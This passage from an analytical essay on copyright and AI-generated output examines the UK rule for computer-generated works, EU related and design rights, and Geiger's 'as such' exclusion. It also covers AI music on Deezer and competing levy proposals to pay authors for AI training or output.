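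The rule also has a logical flaw. It applies only to original works, and British courts now use the same test of originality as the Court of Justice, so a work has to show an author's personality and yet have no human author. Geiger cites the scholar Blaszczyk, who considers the concept incoherent. The government thinks a court would probably find some meaning for the rule, since Parliament clearly intended it to have one, but can't say what an original work without an author would look like. British courts have rarely had to consider the matter, and similar provisions in India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore are also largely untested.

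In its consultation of 2024 and 2025, the government asked who uses the rule and whether to keep it. Of the online respondents who answered, 78 per cent didn't want to keep it. Creative industries and individual creators dominated the consultation, so the figure mainly reflects their views. Few AI companies defended the rule either, which matters more because they were supposed to benefit from it. However, 41 per cent of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected removal to have a negative effect. The most common explanation was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

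In March 2026 the government proposed abolishing the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", while keeping copyright for AI-assisted works. It hasn't yet changed the law and will keep monitoring how people use the rule. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, noted in a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026) that the government had still not said what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright in general.

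The British rule shows that a legislature can protect authorless works, but not that doing so is useful. It also doesn't show that such protection is harmless, because for most of the time the rule has existed, few computers could write a readable story or paint a convincing picture. A government is willing to abolish this right, which qualifies what Geiger says about repeal, but that is probably because so few people depend on it. An industry supported the database right, and one would soon support a right in AI outputs if people actually used it.

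### Existing rights that may already cover AI outputs

Some AI-generated outputs may already have protection in the EU. COMMUNIA points out that most related rights don't require creativity. Someone who prompts a system to generate a song or a video could claim the record producer's or film producer's right in the recording. An automated broadcast might qualify for the broadcaster's right, and an AI-generated publication for the press publisher's right. COMMUNIA regards this as a problem because these rights exist to reward effort and investment, and someone who writes a one-sentence prompt has contributed little of either.

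The position is clearer in the UK, where the government says that AI-generated recordings and films would stay protected if Parliament abolished section 9(3), and that abolition would mainly affect text and images. In both places, a related right covers the recording but not the composition, so another musician could perform and record the same AI-generated tune without infringing the producer's right.

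Design law, which protects the appearance of products, may cover some images and objects. Breuking (2026) reports in *The IP protection of AI output* that he and a colleague at a Dutch law firm asked Midjourney for "a picture of a plate with legal images on it" and applied to register the result, a plate showing Lady Justice, as an EU design. They stated in the application that no human had edited the design. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) registered it, and it is still on the register.

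The registration is limited evidence, because the EUIPO doesn't check whether a design is new before registering it, and no court has ruled on the plate. Breuking's better evidence is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Deity Shoes*, about shoes assembled from components in a supplier's catalogue. The Court held that a design must be new and have individual character, but that its designer need not have made a creative effort. Breuking infers that fully AI-generated designs can qualify for protection, and that EU law doesn't require a human designer. Even if it did, he argues, the person who wrote the prompt could count as one. The judgment supports his argument that creative effort isn't required, but it doesn't settle the rest, because people had put the shoes together.

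If Breuking is right, protection could arise without registration. Unregistered EU design protection lasts three years from the date the design becomes available to the public and covers only copying. This is quite close to the short investment right Geiger can imagine, although design protection does not extend to text or music.

These rights weaken the case for a new one, because investors in AI-generated music, film and product design may be better protected than they appear. They also create a difficulty for Geiger. If investment alone should never justify an exclusive right, he would have to restrict related rights and design law as well as keep AI outputs out of copyright.

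### Excluding raw output "as such"

Geiger's legislative proposal deals only with copyright. He suggests declaring that AI-generated content in its "raw, unaltered form" is not a copyrighted work. His model is Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, which lists things that don't count as inventions. Computer programs are on the list, but the article excludes them only "as such". Geiger wants a similar rule to leave room for works that combine AI with human creativity, discourage judges from abandoning the unwritten requirement of a human author, and make claimants argue harder that their contribution was decisive.

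Software is a discouraging precedent. The European Patent Office won't grant a patent for a program with no technical character, but it will grant one for a technical invention that runs on software, such as a better way to control an engine. Applicants have learned to describe their programs as technical inventions, and many have obtained patents. The Commission proposed a directive on computer-implemented inventions to settle the law, but the European Parliament overwhelmingly rejected it in 2005. Geiger himself complains that the Patent Office's unclear practice left lasting uncertainty that harmed many European businesses. Much of that uncertainty concerned the two words he wants to borrow.

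A copyright version would invite the same kind of drafting. Claimants would describe their prompts as artistic direction and their choice among four pictures as editing. A patent examiner reviews an application before granting a patent, but copyright arises automatically, so nobody would apply the exclusion until a dispute reached court. Until then, people could claim copyright in raw output and demand payment for it.

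The words "raw, unaltered" are also hard to reconcile with Geiger's account of authorship. He accepts that a person may make creative choices before the machine generates the output. Someone could plan a picture in detail, steer the system through dozens of drafts and leave the last one unaltered. That picture may well express the user's choices. If the exclusion covers it, Geiger's rule would deny copyright to some human authors. If it doesn't, "raw" means "without enough human creativity", and courts must still decide how much is enough, as they already do.

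Cabay, in *Going Deep*, considers the division between AI-generated and AI-assisted output misleading because human involvement varies by degree. He argues that protecting some AI-assisted outputs could cause the same harm as protecting AI-generated ones. He would therefore also ask whether the system could have produced the same or a similar result without the person's choices. This test addresses a harm that Geiger's exclusion misses, but a court applying it would need to know a lot about what a particular model is likely to generate.

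The exclusion would still have some value, because it would make a human author an explicit requirement and, in the plainest cases, stop national courts from following the Beijing Internet Court's generous approach to prompts. In the EU, however, it would mostly confirm what the Court of Justice's case law already implies. It also wouldn't guarantee that raw output stays free for everyone to use. Computer programs didn't enter the public domain when the Patent Convention excluded them from patentability, because developers relied on copyright instead.

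### Where the EU institutions stand

Cabay recounts that the explanatory statement to a 2017 European Parliament report on robotics contained a request for the Commission to develop criteria for copyright in works that computers or robots produce. The Parliament dropped the request from its final resolution. In 2020 the Commission asked what protection to give to "products created with the help of AI technologies", but didn't propose an answer.

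In its resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament came close to Geiger's position. It insisted that fully AI-generated content which doesn't meet the established criteria should "remain ineligible for copyright protection", which is almost circular if read literally. More significantly, it wanted the "public domain status" of such outputs to be "clearly determined". A new related right would be incompatible with that request, and existing related rights are already hard to reconcile with it. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can formally propose EU copyright legislation.

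The European Commission hasn't taken up the request. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) responds to many of the resolution's paragraphs by number but omits the one on the status of outputs. It does announce a review of the 2019 copyright directive and says the Commission will explore whether AI requires changes to EU copyright law.

A consultation followed on 29 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), it covers the use of protected content in AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and record producers, and scientific research. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has section headings on licensing, enforcement and AI imitations of performers, but none on the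 protection of AI outputs.

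## What would protection, or its absence, mean for human creators and the public domain?

Under current EU law, anyone may copy most raw AI output, unless a related right or a design right covers it. Human creators can use this free material, but they must also compete with it. If legislatures protected the output instead, creators would face a vast number of new exclusive rights, which worries Geiger more.

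### A million protected melodies

Geiger expects that easily granted protection would cover "countless creations", because an AI system can produce huge amounts of new material quickly and cheaply. He asks how much creative space people would have left, and warns that such protection could strongly deter later creators.

Suppose a firm generates a million melodies, posts them online and owns the copyright in all of them. A songwriter who has never heard any of them doesn't infringe by writing a tune that closely resembles one, because copyright forbids copying but not independent creation. A patent is much stronger in this respect, since its owner can enforce it against someone who made the same invention independently.

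The songwriter would have difficulty proving her innocence. Hardly anyone can show directly that they never heard a song, so courts tend to look at how similar the two tunes are and whether the second composer had a chance to hear the first. The firm would point out that its melodies were on the internet. A sensible judge would give little weight to a file that almost nobody had played, but the songwriter would need a lawyer to get the case before one. The firm could scan new releases automatically and demand payments slightly below the cost of a defence. If she had composed with an AI tool trained on the firm's melodies, it would be even harder to show that she hadn't copied.

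The flood argument therefore depends mainly on disputes over whether the songwriter copied, and a legislature could reduce those, for example by making the firm prove that she had heard its melody. People who want to sample or adapt one of the melodies would be worse off than the songwriter, because they do copy and would need permission. Product designers also have more to fear than she does, because the owner of a registered EU design can stop even someone who arrived at the same shape independently. Registration fees are the main obstacle to registering a million designs.

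### The case for leaving outputs free

Geiger writes little directly about the public domain. A footnote in the 2024 article quotes the legal scholar Haochen Sun, who would place works generated solely by autonomous AI systems in the public domain. Geiger says that human creators need to be able to use AI outputs in their own work, and that any extension of exclusive control must leave enough freedom for later creations. One can easily infer that unprotected outputs serve both aims, since nobody needs permission to use them.

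Elmahjub (2025) makes a fuller argument in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, which treats the public domain as the default and copyright as an exception that needs a clear public benefit. Anyone who wants to protect AI output therefore has to prove that protection would bring such a benefit, and Elmahjub finds none of the usual justifications sufficient. Elmahjub shares Geiger's doubts about incentives, agrees with the US Copyright Office's view of prompts, and adds that the output doesn't express the user's personality because the model determines its final form through a partly random process.

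Elmahjub also sees a long history of copyright expansion. The first US copyright statute, in 1790, covered only maps, charts and books, and Congress later added musical compositions, photographs and computer programs. The legal scholar James Boyle has compared this growth to the enclosure of common land in England. Elmahjub predicts that copyright in AI output would take enclosure much further and create billions of orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify. A weaker, or "thin", right would have the same drawback, because people would still have to find out who owned what.

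The prediction about orphan works is convincing, since most people who generate a picture leave no name on it. The presumption in favour of the public domain is harder to defend in Europe, because Elmahjub bases it partly on the US Constitution, which allows copyright to promote progress, whereas the EU Charter lists intellectual property among fundamental rights. Elmahjub is also stricter than Geiger about prompts, and would generally protect only what a person adds to the raw output, such as edits or an arrangement. Geiger also counts creative choices made beforehand.

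This difference matters to artists who work with AI. Geiger discusses Refik Anadol, whose *Unsupervised* was the first work made mainly with AI that the Museum of Modern Art in New York acquired. Anadol's team trained a system on the museum's digital archives and other public sources to produce constantly changing images. Nobody had challenged the work's copyright when Geiger wrote. If a court decided that the machine's contribution predominated, anyone could sell copies. A large public domain gives artists more material, but it may also include work they regard as their own.

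The lack of copyright in raw AI output gives creators who don't use AI a modest commercial advantage. A company that wants to stop competitors from using its jingle has a reason to pay a composer, and protecting AI output would remove that reason. But many customers don't need exclusivity. Someone who wants background music for a video or a picture for a newsletter may not care whether others can use it too, and for these customers free or nearly free AI output competes directly with paid human work.

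### How much human work has AI displaced?

Some of the best current figures come from music, where the streaming service Deezer has used software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. They account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that maximum still applied, genuine listening to these tracks would make up less than half a per cent of all streams.

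The flood of AI-generated tracks has thus arrived even though raw output generally has no copyright in the EU. Refusing protection does, however, keep each new track from adding another copyright.

Deezer is an unusually difficult market for AI music because it removes the tracks it detects from its recommendations and pays no royalties for fraudulent streams. Listeners elsewhere may hear more of it. Deezer (2026) reports that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track was enough to be counted, so the figure is weak evidence of how much AI music they played. Yet in an Ipsos survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. AI music can evidently take a human musician's place without the listener choosing it.

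In the same survey, 69 per cent of people thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, though this figure measures opinion rather than lost income. The answers also roughly match Geiger's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a substitute: 54 per cent found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, but 45 per cent accepted the use of AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

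Evidence on earnings is thinner. Deezer cites a projection by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, are at risk by 2028. This is a forecast, and CISAC represents the people who would lose the money. In a December 2023 review for Jotwell, Geiger pointed to a study of an online labour market by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou as part of the first empirical evidence. They found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations lost work and income after new generative systems came out. The study measured actual jobs, but it covers only the first months of a technology that has since improved greatly.

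Geiger also cites more reassuring research by Ploin and colleagues at Oxford, who interviewed artists using machine learning in 2022 and concluded that their relationship to their media was essentially unchanged. He uses this to argue against treating AI and authors as opponents. However, artists who choose to work with AI are the least likely to feel replaced by it, and the interviews took place before most of their customers could generate a usable picture themselves.

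### Paying authors for training

Geiger wants to compensate authors when their works are used to train AI systems, without creating any right in the outputs. EU law has permitted commercial text and data mining since 2019, unless the right holder opts out, and the AI Act applies this rule to general-purpose AI models. Geiger would replace the opt-out with a remuneration right. Authors could no longer forbid the use of their works to train generative AI, but commercial developers would have to pay them, probably through collecting societies.

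Geiger expects the opt-out to lead to licensing deals that favour large companies and rightholders over authors. A developer needs so many works that only the largest companies can afford to license them, and authors would often have to negotiate for a share with the publishers and producers who hold the rights. In a June 2025 talk, summarised by Infojustice, he accepted, as the UN Committee had, that human rights law doesn't require exclusive rights for authors. Geiger and Iaia (2024) set out the same proposal at greater length in *The Forgotten Creator*. In a related Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, they present it as a way to keep human creativity from becoming a mere instrument of AI.

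The model for a levy on AI training is the private copying levy. Many European countries let people copy works for their own use and charge the makers and importers of copying devices and media, and collecting societies distribute the money. Geiger cites worldwide collections of €1,046 million in 2018. He concedes that publishers and producers currently share in these payments, but sees no reason why the AI levy couldn't go to authors alone.

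Geiger leaves the amount of the payment open. An independent body would monitor it, taking account of authors' likely losses without making training too expensive for start-ups. It may be impossible to do both. Even if the new right raised as much as all private copying levies did in 2018, it would cover only about a quarter of the €4 billion that CISAC and PMP Strategy consider at risk. Payment would also depend on whose works developers used, so an illustrator whose pictures were never in a training set could lose all her commissions and receive nothing, while a bestselling novelist whose books were used would be paid even if her sales hadn't suffered.

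The French bill of September 2023, by contrast, would have compensated creators whose works were used in training by giving them authorship of the output. It would also have given right holders control over the training, and Geiger objects that start-ups couldn't clear all the rights. The bill would have been disastrous for the public domain, because every output would have had perhaps millions of co-owners. Elmahjub likewise rejects rights in outputs as a way to pay those creators and prefers statutory licences or levies aimed at the training itself.

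### Senftleben's levy on outputs

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, shares Geiger's aim but would collect the money later. He proposed an AI levy in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) and developed it in *Win-Win* (2025). Under the later version, developers could train on human works without paying or observing opt-outs. Once they put a system on the market that can produce substitutes for human works, they would owe a lump sum, such as a percentage of their revenue. One possible test of whether a system can produce such substitutes is whether its output would count as original if a person had made it.

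Money from the levy would go to collecting societies, largely for social and cultural funds that support living authors. Senftleben also wants the levy to make AI content more expensive, possibly by enough to offset its lower production costs. Geiger doesn't propose this. If the levy were that high, it would protect human creators from competition as well as compensate them, but the public would pay more for AI tools.

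A levy on outputs needs a legal justification, because an output may borrow only ideas and styles, which copyright doesn't protect. Senftleben bases one on the *domaine public payant*, or paying public domain, in which those who exploit works whose copyright has expired pay to support living authors. The German government included the idea in its proposal for the 1965 Copyright Act, but the legislature dropped it. In 1990 the legal scholar Adolf Dietz proposed giving such a right to the "community of authors". Senftleben argues that the case is stronger for AI, because Beethoven didn't need today's composers, while an AI system couldn't write music without human works somewhere in its training.

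Geiger calls the proposed levy on outputs innovative but gives three reasons for charging at the training stage instead. Charging at that stage would make clear to developers that training is lawful. It also fits a European tradition of permitted but paid uses, which has established rules for distributing the money. Finally, supporters of a strong public domain may want to help authors without accepting that anyone should pay for public domain material. Geiger repeated these points in his November 2025 Munich lecture, where he also acknowledged that a levy on outputs has an advantage when a company trains its system outside the EU.

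Legal certainty is no longer a good reason to prefer Geiger's plan, because Senftleben's 2025 version would also permit training. The objection about the public domain is only partly right, because under Senftleben's levy the AI provider pays, and anyone could still copy a finished output for free. But people who think nobody should pay for using ideas and styles would have reason to object.

Senftleben replies that the two plans are compatible. A levy on outputs can count as delayed payment for training, due when the system starts to earn money. Private copying levies already separate payment from copying in a similar way, since manufacturers pay for copies their customers will make later. On this view, he doesn't need the paying public domain.

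This reply works well for a model trained in the EU, but it is less convincing for one trained in Japan or the United States, where the copying took place outside the reach of EU copyright law. To charge the provider of such a model, the EU would have to justify the levy by what happens in Europe, which leads back to the paying public domain or something like it. The reply therefore helps least where Geiger concedes that an output levy has an advantage.

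Both plans also face an objection from Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar. She argues that a collective scheme for billions of works would be very difficult to administer and would pay most individual authors little. Senftleben answers that collecting societies could divide the money by type of work and put much of it into shared funds. In 2013 the Court of Justice accepted such indirect payments in a case about Austria, where half of the private copying levy went to social and cultural institutions. Samuelson's objection is harder for Geiger to answer because he wants the money to benefit creators directly.

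### Outputs that copy or offend

Geiger's remuneration right would cover only training. If a system reproduced a substantial part of a protected song, the author could still sue. Geiger regards this as a safeguard against using AI to make identical copies that compete with the original. An output that came too close to a work without being identical could also infringe, although exceptions for parody and pastiche might apply. Two days before his lecture, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its system had memorised and reproduced.

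Consequently, an output without copyright of its own isn't always safe to reuse. Someone who copies an AI-generated lyric may unknowingly copy a protected song. Authors can't use infringement law against most of the competition they face, because a new song in a musician's style usually copies nothing that copyright protects.

Geiger would let authors use their moral rights to object when someone trains an AI system on their works to produce racist, discriminatory or otherwise offensive material. He reasons that the weaker the developer's human rights claim to train the system, the stronger the author's moral claim. This reasoning fits a system built for a hateful purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer has a legitimate purpose and a user asks for the offensive output. The author would then have to object to the output rather than to the training,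 and Geiger notes that this objection most resembles a traditional moral rights case when people can still recognise the original work.
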